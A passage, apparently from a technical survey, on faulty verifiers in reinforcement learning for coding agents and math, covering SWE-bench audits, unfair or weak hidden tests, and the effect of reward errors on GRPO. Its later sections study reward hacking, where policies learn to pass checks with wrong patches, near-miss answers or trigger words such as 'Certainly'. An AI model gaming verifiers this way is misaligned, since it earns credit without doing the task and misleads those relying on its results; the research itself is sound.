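|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 32.9% → 0% | 100% → 98.3% | The three newly rejected programs had bugs | Keep |
| 20 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 92.7% | A valid test exposed bugs | Keep |
| 77 | 20.3% → 3.0% | 100% → 80.5% | The original tests missed many details of a hard problem | Keep |
| 67 | 5.3% → 0% | 100% → 11.8% | Oversized inputs made correct programs time out | Reject |
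| 97 | 27.6% → 0% | 100% → 48.0% | An input broke the problem's rules | Reject |
| 88 | 2.0% → 0% | 100% → 18.2% | Most correct programs still failed after the worst tests were gone | Reject |

No wrong program passes the test suite for problem 67 any more, so its false-positive rate is zero. But the suite has become nearly useless because it also rejects correct programs, which the false-positive rate doesn't measure.

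Chambon and colleagues can keep a new test even if some known-correct programs fail it, whereas requiring every one to pass would throw out the good tests for problems 103 and 20. They remove a test if more than 20% of the correct programs time out on it, or if more than 40% crash or give a different answer, with caps on how many tests each rule can remove. They then discard the whole problem if it has lost more than 25% of its correct programs, if fewer than five remain, or if more than 5% of the wrong programs still pass.

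These thresholds are a compromise. When a family of similar programs all fail one test, the programs might share a bug or the test might be invalid, and the percentages don't distinguish these cases. Strict filtering also favors easy problems, whose original tests were already adequate. Filtering the new correctness tests reduced the pool from 3,928 problems to 3,061. Some of the problems lost had several valid outputs, and the team removed them instead of writing checkers.

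The additional correctness tests did not clearly improve training. Chambon and colleagues trained three models on about 1,000 of the resulting problems, with and without these tests in the reward. On LiveCodeBench, the models trained with them scored 1.1 to 2.0 points lower. These differences are close to the variation the team measured between repeated runs, so they are too small to establish that the tests did harm. The gains reported for HardTests and RobustTests may still not carry over to every dataset, particularly one whose builders have already removed the problems with the least reliable tests.

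## Hidden tests for changes to real software projects

A competition problem specifies what a program must output, but a request to change an existing software project is usually much vaguer. A user may report that a function gives the wrong result and leave the developers to decide how to fix it, what to name any new functions and how to word an error message. Many training sets for coding agents (language models that read files, edit code and run commands) take such requests from real projects and use the developers' tests as the verifier. The developers wrote those tests for their own fix, so the tests can reject a different fix that solves the problem equally well.

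### How a pull request becomes a task

On GitHub, the largest site for open-source code, people report bugs and request features in posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a developer submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, turned pairs of issues and pull requests into tasks for language models. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, according to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025).

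Training sets are built the same way. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audits one of them, SWE-Gym, which has 2,438 tasks. The table shows the parts of a SWE-Gym task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so that developers can test their programs without using the real ones.

| Part of the task | In the moto example | Visible to the agent |
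|---|---|---|
| Old code | The project just before the fix | Yes |
| Issue | Removing a permission that doesn't exist should raise an error, as it does on Amazon's service | Yes |
| Reference fix | The change that the developers accepted | No |
| Fail-to-pass tests | The error must appear, with a particular message | No |
| Pass-to-pass tests | Existing features must keep working | No |

The agent edits the old code and submits its changes as a patch. The verifier then runs the hidden tests, and the patch earns a reward of 1 only if it passes all of them.

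The base model, Qwen3.5-9B, failed the moto task in all eight attempts. The test requires the exact message "No policy is associated with the given resource", which the issue doesn't mention. When the researchers added a sentence with this message to the issue, the model passed in seven of eight attempts.

In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated the method on a far larger scale. They reduced about 33.3 million pull requests to 807,693 tasks from 52,960 projects, a task coverage of about 2.4%. Most of the loss came from early filters, which removed very large changes and any pull request without tests. A building agent then set up each project and wrote a script to run its tests. The script had to fail on the old code and succeed on the fixed code.

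Some scripts met this requirement by searching the source files for text that appears only in the reference fix, without running the program. The team therefore had a model inspect every script and reject those that didn't run it.

### What the reference fix can prove

Most collections admit a task after running its tests on the old code, where the fail-to-pass tests must fail, and on the reference fix, where every test must pass. This proves that at least one patch can earn the reward, but not that the tests judge other patches correctly. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. The usual check covers only the reference fix and the unchanged code, while an agent in training submits thousands of other patches.

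Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some tests in SWE-Universe don't match their task descriptions. They built a model to judge task quality, and it was 78.72% accurate on human-labeled tasks. SWE-Universe has 38 times as many tasks as SWE-rebench, an earlier collection, and is about as good by the model's ratings. Automation on this scale evidently didn't reduce quality, but the model misjudges about one task in five, so its ratings can't establish that any particular task is fair.

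Alibaba's Qwen team, which also worked on SWE-Universe, describes a later version of the judge in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The judge is much better at recognizing clear instructions than at recognizing tests that match them, with F1 scores above 90% for clarity and between 75% and 81% for matching tests. To judge the match, the model has to work out which behavior the tests cover, which can require reading much of the project's code.

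### OpenAI's two audits

In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers checking each task for unclear issue descriptions and unfair tests. It published 500 tasks that passed the review under the name SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that many unfair tests got through anyway.

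The audit covered 138 tasks that o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of all 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow, enforcing details of the reference fix that a correct solution doesn't need. In 18.8%, they were too wide, checking features that the task description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other problems.

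A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. The issue is a request for pylint's diagram generator to use a program's type hints. The reference fix happens to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. If an agent puts the same logic in a function with another name, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run.

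The tests for one SymPy task cover problems that the task description leaves out. The original pull request fixed three problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, and its tests cover all three. The description includes only one of them, a missing root at zero. Models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 had failed them, and an unfair test is one cause of failure, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for all of SWE-bench Verified. The rate for the whole benchmark is 82 out of 500, or 16.4%, if the other 362 tasks have no faults, and higher if any do.

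*PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) examined all 500 tasks and found a mismatch between issue and pull request in 68 of them (13.6%). This is below even the 16.4%, so the two teams must have applied different standards. Wang and colleagues counted an issue as incomplete only if a project maintainer had asked for missing information or the developers had later agreed on a different goal. They recorded only one task whose tests require exact text that the issue doesn't give. They also included some mismatches that don't make tests unfair, such as pull requests that finish an earlier fix.

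In both audits, faults in tasks are associated with agents failing to solve them. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch in 41.2% of the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents on the public leaderboard had solved, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved.

A model can still pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original fix. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one, a change to the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't specify. The model's reasoning included a statement that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Such a test partly measures whether the model's training data included the project's later history.

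OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer, and people wrote additional requirements for each issue to make the tests fairer. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

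For this audit, an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 judged broken (27.4% of the public set). Five engineers also independently reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were counted as broken (34.1%). The rate of about 30% therefore describes the full public set, unlike the 59.4% from February. It could still be too low, since nobody reviewed the 445 tasks the filter hadn't flagged.

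OpenAI sorted the faults into overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions and tests that cover too little. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space but whose hidden test requires two, so a solution that follows the instructions exactly fails. The engineers named tests that cover too little as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

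### Repairing SWE-bench Pro

Dan and colleagues published a corrected version of SWE-bench Pro in October 2026. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing tasks that automatic audits had flagged. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Tests contradict the instructions | 10 | 5 |
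| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests cover too little | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading program or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Repaired and discarded tasks make up 66% of the set, but they did not necessarily all give wrong verdicts. Nearly half of them had repairs to the grading setup, and many of those repairs only limited the run to the relevant tests. The 156 tasks with unstated or contradictory requirements, 21% of the original set, more closely match OpenAI's complaint about unfair tests.

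The grading faults often involved recording a failure when tests had not run. In one task, every correct patch had to edit a sample configuration file that the hidden tests also modified. The grading program couldn't apply both changes, so it recorded a failure without running the tests. Across the benchmark, this problem caused 44 runs by two models to be recorded as failures. In another project, a test needed software that wasn't installed, and the grading program counted the skipped test as failed.

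The engineers added missing requirements to the instructions rather than changing the tests to suit them. If they couldn't do this without revealing the solution, they discarded the task. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then wrote a solution from the edited instructions. The team kept the repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests. A second passing solution is better evidence of fairness than the reference fix alone, although it is only one alternative.

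The best system solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and each task was solved by at least one leading system. One task asked the agent to list the applications installed on a Mac, and the hidden test required the name "Sample" where most agents reported "Sample.app". None of the tested systems had solved the original version, but all five systems shown for this task solved it once the instructions said to remove the ".app" ending. Many of the earlier failures clearly didn't come from a lack of programming ability, though some of the improvement on the benchmark comes from the easier instructions, and models may also remember fixes from public code.

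### Tests that reject correct fixes in a training set

An unfair benchmark task gives a model a lower score than it deserves, and if the task is used in training, it also changes the model. In an audit of SWE-Gym published in November 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured both kinds of wrong verdict and then tested whether removing faulty tasks improves the trained model.

The team removed duplicates and tasks that didn't run, which left 2,265 tasks. Further screening left 2,001. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then read every assertion (a condition that must hold for a test to pass) in these tasks' fail-to-pass tests and judged whether it could reject a correct fix. Neither was given information about how often models solved the task.

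If a model flagged an assertion, agents based on both models wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix in the relevant detail, then ran the hidden tests on them. A task counted as faulty only if a flagged assertion rejected one of these fixes and the model that wrote the fix judged it a reasonable reading of the issue. When the models disagreed or were unsure, they reviewed each other's fixes and debated the case. Most of the 374 tasks that went to debate did so for one of these reasons, and 171 of the 374 turned out to be acceptable.

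By this standard, 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks (55%) had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. About half of these verdicts involve behavior that the issue doesn't request. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appear in about a fifth of the verdicts, and a task can have more than one cause.

The team tried to repair 588 tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue, and 184 repairs passed all its checks. On repaired tasks measured before and after, the base model succeeded in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts. On unchanged tasks that the team measured again, the average didn't change. This supports the verdicts, since adding information helped where the audit had found it missing. Some repairs also make a task easier in other ways. In one case, the added sentence had to name the function that the test calls, which also tells the agent where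 to make the change.

### Why unsolved tasks are often faulty

To see how these faults relate to difficulty, Zhang and colleagues selected 512 original tasks for training. In eight attempts at each, Qwen3.5-9B had never solved 77 of them and had solved the other 435 between one and seven times. Tests that reject reasonable fixes affected 74% of the tasks it had never solved and 20% of the others. Including faulty tasks that the team later repaired raises these figures to 83% and 28%.

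The sample as a whole has a lower error rate than the full audit, about 28% when the repaired tasks are excluded. The researchers had limited never-solved tasks to 15% of the sample, compared with 54% of the pool they drew from. The error rate of such a collection therefore depends heavily on its share of never-solved tasks.

Eight attempts may be too few to show that a task is unsolvable. The team gave the model 16 more attempts at the never-solved tasks in the wider pool, with a larger budget. Of the tasks it still couldn't solve, 79% were faulty, compared with 34% of those it solved at least once. *The Verification Horizon* also reports more low-quality tasks among those a model never solves. A zero pass rate can result from a faulty verifier, as with math problems whose reference answers are wrong.

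### Human checks and disputed verdicts

Running a test can prove that it rejects a patch, but not that the patch should have passed. Two members of Zhang's team therefore labeled 105 items without seeing the models' verdicts. Forty-five of the items were flagged assertions, and for each one the reviewers decided whether the issue or the existing code determined what the assertion required.

Both reviewers agreed with the audit on 33 of the 45 assertions. They agreed on all 8 from never-solved tasks, but on only 25 of the 37 (68%) from sometimes-solved tasks. Of 30 assertions that the models hadn't flagged, one reviewer considered 3 unfair and the other 1. The audit's figure for sometimes-solved tasks may therefore be too high. If so, the difference between the two groups is larger than reported, because the reviewers agreed with every verdict they checked from never-solved tasks.

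Wang and colleagues' annotators had separately examined SWE-Gym for mismatches between issues and pull requests, and their labels show a similar contrast. In the pool from which Zhang and colleagues drew their sample, the annotators marked 61% of never-solved tasks and 21% of sometimes-solved ones. The two sets of labels agree less well on individual tasks. Among the sometimes-solved tasks, the audit found faults in 46% of those the annotators had marked and 25% of the others.

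Of the 1,091 verdicts against tasks, 128 remained disputed, each supported by only one of the two models. One disputed task comes from MONAI, a library for medical imaging. According to the issue, a conversion function adds an unwanted dimension to arrays that should have none. The hidden test also calls the function on the plain number 5, so a patch that handles only arrays fails. In one model's assessment, the issue is about arrays, so the test checks more than the issue covers. The other model's assessment was that a complete fix should handle both arrays and plain numbers, because the issue identifies the underlying cause and demonstrates it with a plain number.

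Testing cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what the issue asks for. Leaving out every disputed verdict lowers the share of faulty tasks from 55% to 48%. In the training sample, the share is 68% for never-solved tasks and 13% for sometimes-solved ones if only verdicts that both models supported are counted.

### Wrong patches that pass

The same tests can also pass incorrect patches. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 distinct patches that had passed the tests on tasks that survived the audit. They counted a patch as wrong only if both models labeled it incorrect and a script showed that it introduced a new error. To show this, the script had to produce the same output with the original code and the reference fix, but a different output with the patch.

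By this rule, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong. Another 37.3% were undetermined, because at least one model didn't label them correct but there wasn't enough evidence to count them as wrong. These include 172 patches that both models considered incorrect but no script confirmed as wrong. The rule also misses incomplete fixes that leave the original bug in place without causing new damage.

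The 26.1% is the share of accepted patches that the audit counted as wrong, not the verifier's false-positive rate. The verifier's precision was between 37% and 74%, depending on how many of the undetermined patches were correct. Even the upper figure is uncertain, because when the two human reviewers examined 15 of the patches counted as wrong, one agreed with the audit on 10 and the other on 12.

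Wrong patches made up 19% to 36% of passing patches at every level of difficulty, so removing hard tasks wouldn't remove them. Unfair tests, by contrast, are concentrated in the tasks that were never solved. In one example from pandas, a data-analysis library, a patch passed every original test but ignored an option that lets the user choose the type of the result.

Benchmarks have the same weakness. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from 30 leading agents, and the top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The *SWE-ABS* slides describe a Django task in which the program must convert a password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

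But stricter tests can also be unfair. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues first had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the reference fix. The reported scores come from the revised tests.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found that 22.4% of 49 sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks accept a patch known to behave differently from the reference fix. The figure was 57.8% when a stronger model wrote the patches.

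Developers also judge patches by standards that tests don't cover. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written pull requests. It found that maintainers would reject many patches that pass SWE-bench. They could reject a patch for poor code quality as well as for faulty behavior, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the tests missed a bug.

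### Training on audited tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The original set had 77 never-solved tasks. The filtered set replaced these with sometimes-solved ones, without checking their tests. The audited set also had 77 never-solved tasks, and its average difficulty was almost the same as the original set's. The fourth set was the audited one with extra tests against wrong patches.

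The table shows the average share of tasks solved in one attempt. The two benchmarks are 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from the corrected SWE-bench Pro, and neither shares a project with the training tasks.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain over the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 points |
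| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 points |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 points |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | 4.5 points |

Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than models trained on the original tasks, and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. The published spread between runs implies a standard error of about 1.4 points for each difference, so neither is conclusive alone. However, every run on audited tasks had a larger average gain across the two benchmarks than any run on the original tasks.

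Replacing the never-solved tasks gave no overall gain, but this result is less certain because one of the three runs did unusually badly on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain would be 2.3 points, above the original set's 1.4 but still below the audited set's 3.9.

The training records suggest why the filter had so little effect. Faulty tasks that the model never solves rarely produce a gradient, since nearly all their rollouts receive the same reward of 0. They made up 11.1% of the original set but supplied 0.9% of the groups that produced a gradient. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves supplied 19.5% of those groups, and the filter keeps all of these tasks.

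One of these tasks asks for a warning that a way of loading data in pandas will soon be removed. The issue doesn't give the wording, but the test requires the developers' exact text. In one group of eight rollouts, every patch added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the original sentence, and four others failed only because of their wording. GRPO therefore rewarded the model for matching a sentence it had no fair way of knowing.

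Another task has the opposite problem, a test that covers too much. The issue asks for one function in moto to return its results in pages, but the test also requires this of a second function. Of 40 rollouts, 30 did what the issue asked and received no reward. The only rollout that earned a reward had also changed the second function, so the update encouraged the model to do more than the issue requested.

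The experiment can't show which part of the audit produced the gain, because the audited set has fewer unfair tests and its never-solved tasks are also ones the model can eventually learn to solve. Only 42 of the set's 512 tasks have a repaired issue, so the result mostly reflects removing and replacing tasks. It also comes from one model and one source of tasks. When the Qwen team removed SWE-Universe tasks that its judge rated poorly, scores also improved on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but changed little on SWE-bench Verified.

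### Do stronger tests help?

To build the set with extra tests, Zhang and colleagues turned the scripts that had exposed wrong patches into 493 new tests on 143 tasks. In a sample of passing patches from training, these tests caught about a quarter of the wrong ones. Compared with the audited set alone, scores changed by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on SWE-bench Pro, both well within the variation between runs.

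The average training reward on those 143 tasks was about 13 points lower with the new tests. When the team used these tests to regrade patches from the runs without them, the reward fell by about as much, so the difference came almost entirely from stricter grading. In the two runs that the team compared, training with the new tests made the model only 0.4 and 1.8 points more likely to pass them.

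The benchmark scores can't show whether the model learned to write fewer wrong patches that pass tests, because the benchmarks' own tests accept such patches too. If a model stopped breaking untested features, its score would not rise as a result.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result. The team collected 17,861 tasks from three training sets, all of which had passed the usual check with the reference fix. In 5,351 of them (30%), a plausible but wrong patch still earned full reward. The team strengthened the tests for most of these 5,351 tasks and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4,889 of them, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones.

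The model reached 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps of training with stronger tests, but didn't exceed 55.5% in 350 steps with the original tests. After 250 steps, it appeared to master fewer training tasks with the stronger tests (29.0%) than with the original ones (40.9%), because some solutions that passed the original tests were wrong.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. Every task in Liu and colleagues' comparison had tests known to be too weak, and they strengthened all of them, whereas Zhang and colleagues added tests to only 28% of their tasks and caught only a quarter of the wrong patches. But Liu and colleagues ran each version only once, and Zhang and colleagues' repeated runs on the same data differed by as much as 4.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, more than the 3.6-point gap between 59.1% and 55.5%.

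## How wrong and missing verdicts change training

GRPO compares each rollout with the others in its group, so one wrong verdict changes the advantage of every rollout in that group. Simple algebra gives the effect of random errors on the average update, but it can be badly misleading if the policy can learn to cause the errors.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Let $c$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $r$ be the verifier's reward. The verifier accepts a correct response with probability $1-\rho^-$ and a wrong one with probability $\rho^+$, so the expected reward is

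$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,c = \rho^+ + J\,c$$

The $\rho^+$ term is the same for every response, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group's average. Correct and wrong responses then differ by $J$ on average, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. If $J$ is zero, the verifier accepts both kinds equally often and the rewards carry no information about correctness. If $J$ is negative, training favors wrong answers.

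GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct. With a perfect verifier, the correct rollouts have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the verifier rejects one of the four correct rollouts, the mean falls to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484. The three accepted rollouts then have an advantage of +1.29, while the rejected correct one gets −0.77, the same as the four wrong ones. The update therefore pushes harder toward three of the correct solutions and away from the fourth.

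Averaged over all four correct rollouts, the advantage is +0.77, so the gap between correct and wrong has shrunk from 2 to 1.55. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this gap in general as

$$\frac{J}{s}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards that the verifier actually gives. In the example, $J$ is 0.75 and 0.75/0.484 is 1.55.

Verifier errors also change $s$, so the gap can shrink by more than the factor $J$. For example, if the policy solves a problem 10% of the time and both of the verifier's error rates are 25%, $J$ is 0.5. The errors raise $s$ from 0.30 to 0.46, and the gap falls to a third of its original size instead of half.

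### Groups without a gradient

A group produces a gradient only if it contains both accepted and rejected rollouts. If the verifier accepts a share $q$ of the policy's responses to a problem, and the verdicts are independent, the chance that a group of eight carries a gradient is

$$1-q^8-(1-q)^8$$

Suppose the policy solves a problem 20% of the time. With a perfect verifier, $q$ is 0.20 and the chance that a group carries a gradient is 0.83. If the verifier rejects three quarters of the correct answers, $q$ drops to 0.05 and the chance to 0.34. If it rejects all of them, both are zero, and the policy learns nothing from the problem however often it solves it. Using 16 rollouts per group raises the chance to 0.56 when $q=0.05$, but no group size helps when $q=0$.

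Correlated errors make this worse. If a policy solves every problem 40% of the time and a verifier rejects half of its correct answers at random, $q$ is 0.20 on every problem and 83% of groups produce a gradient. If the verifier instead rejects every correct answer on half of the problems and none on the rest, only 49% of groups do. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that errors cluster like this, with a correlation of 0.53 among the failures in groups of eight, although part of that may come from some problems being harder. In the TinyV experiments, about 15% of groups early in training contained a correct answer but lost their gradient because the verifier rejected correct answers.

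False positives can create a gradient where there should be none. If the policy never solves a problem but the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, a third of the groups still produce a gradient, and all of it rewards wrong answers.

Missing verdicts enter the same calculation once the training code assigns them rewards. If a check crashes on a correct response and the code assigns 0, the update is the same as if the verifier had rejected the response. With crashes scored as 0, the cascade in Xin's audit would have a false-negative rate of 12.7% on equivalent answers, although it rejected none of them. A wrong response should get 0 anyway, so only crashes on correct responses reduce $J$.

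Similarly, Rad and colleagues point out that the training library verl gives 0 to any response that exceeds the length limit. They suspect that this added false negatives to some of their runs, particularly where training was making the policy worse and its responses longer.

### How much random error training survives

Rad and colleagues used the gap $J/s$ to predict a whole training run. For a problem that the policy solves with probability $p$, their simplest model gives

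$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so $J$ alone decides the direction. As long as $J$ is above zero and the policy sometimes solves the problem, $p$ keeps rising toward 1. Random errors would then change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, which the paper summarizes as "rate, not fate".

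To test this, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, flipping the test verdicts at chosen rates, with five runs per setting. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
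| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Each change went in the predicted direction, including the near-total loss of ability when $J$ was only slightly negative. The noisy runs learned more slowly, but the experiment stopped after 1,410 steps, so it doesn't show whether they would eventually have caught up.

In the two rows at $J=0.3$, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The paper connects this to its theory of late training, but under that theory a verifier with no false negatives should do better, and it did worse. The signal early in training explains the result better. At a solve rate of 12.8%, the formula gives a gap of 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. In groups of eight, many of which would have no accepted rollout, the average gaps are about 0.75 and 0.60. Most responses to hard problems are wrong, so a verifier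 that accepts wrong responses has many more chances to make a mistake than one that rejects correct responses.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found even more tolerance of wrong rewards in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that, with the rewards inverted for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without the inversions. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, Qwen didn't learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower progress.

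How the errors are arranged also matters. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* describes training Qwen3-8B on 374 MBPP problems and testing it on 90 others. The main experiment inverted all the verdicts in a group at once, with a fixed probability. Late in training, the average reward on the test problems was 0.890 without noise. It stayed within 1 point of that at noise rates up to 20%, was 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The differences at noise rates up to 30% are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

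Inverting individual rollouts did more harm than inverting whole groups. At a noise rate of 10%, the best reward was 0.864 with individual inversions and 0.891 with group inversions, compared with 0.900 for clean training. The individual setting had only two runs, but a second model showed the same pattern.

Groups in which every rollout is correct probably explain part of this. Inverting the verdicts for the whole group leaves all the rewards equal, so there is still no gradient. Inverting one verdict out of eight gives that rollout an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38, although all eight are correct. If each verdict had an independent 10% chance of being inverted, 57% of all-correct groups would contain at least one such false contrast. Late in training, most groups for easy problems are all correct, so the noise grows as the policy improves.

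Other training settings tolerate much less noise. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues' models lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points to random flips. Those runs had a fixed length, no limit on how far one step could change the probabilities, and a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back toward its starting point. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that such a penalty makes accuracy settle at a level that depends on $J$. If so, longer training would not recover the loss.

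Results from Qwen models on MATH-500 are also questionable. Gupta and Joshi summarize a study by Shao and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on this benchmark from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but memorization is one possibility, since the model can reproduce 54.6% of MATH-500 from the first 60% of each problem. If random rewards alone can raise a score this much, a high score after training on noisy rewards is weak evidence that the model learned from the correct ones.

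### Wrong labels from the model's own errors

Shao and colleagues had also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reference answers that were supposedly all wrong, and its accuracy ended within 5% of clean training. Zhu and Kang dispute this result. The references were the model's own answers to DeepScaleR problems, and at least 16% of them were correct. Zhu and Kang removed the correct ones and repeated the training with only wrong references.

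The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC than a model trained on correct references. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting something in a box. All these runs lasted three epochs because further training brought no improvement, so the lower scores were not just a result of slower learning.

A wrong reference answer affects training differently from random noise. Suppose 40% of the policy's answers to a problem are correct, 20% match the wrong reference and 40% are wrong in other ways. The verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts a third of the wrong ones, so $J$ is −0.33 for this problem. Random errors tend to average out, but the reference doesn't change, so every later visit to the problem reinforces the same mistake.

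The training records fit this account. The average reward was 149% higher with wrong references than with correct ones, because the model already tended to give those wrong answers. The model's responses became shorter and less varied. When it was given several attempts per problem, the share of problems it solved was up to 6.1 percentage points lower after training than before.

Using random integers as references did even more damage, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. The $J$ formula doesn't predict this, because a random integer seldom matches any answer, so most groups should carry no gradient. Rare accidental matches may be the cause, since a single accepted rollout in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87.

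Gupta and Joshi conclude that the two sides of the dispute studied different kinds of error, which explains much of the disagreement. But the results also conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Zhu and Kang measured an average loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong references, and a loss of over 3 points on MATH-500 with 50%. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 with 40% of questions inverted. The comparison is rough because the models and algorithms differ, but in both sets of runs the policy still learned a lot and ended a few points short.

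Whether a loss of that size is tolerable depends on the cost of avoiding it. Zhu and Kang also tested ordinary human errors by comparing training on 600 original BIRD database questions with training on their corrected versions. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original versions. Correcting 600 examples by hand is cheap compared with training models this large.

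### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

A wrong reference answer rewards one particular answer to one problem. A more dangerous error is a systematic false positive triggered by something the policy can write in response to any problem. Egashira and colleagues studied these errors on decimal sums from Reasoning Gym, like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check the sums exactly, so the researchers could add errors they had designed and track the policy's true accuracy alongside its reward.

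Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B trained for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem. The table shows their true accuracy afterward on 500 other problems. Before training, Qwen got 20.6% right and OLMo 16.2%.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen | OLMo | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
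| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers containing `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly slowed training. When the verifier rejected answers containing a common LaTeX command, the policy stopped using the command and then learned normally. But OLMo was at 80.0% when its run ended, still 13.5 points below clean training, so "slowed" may understate the effect there.

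Accuracy plateaued because the policy learned to produce near misses. By about step 50, the verifier accepted almost every wrong answer that OLMo or Qwen gave under the tolerance rule. Nearly all rollouts in a group then received the same reward, so the gradient disappeared.

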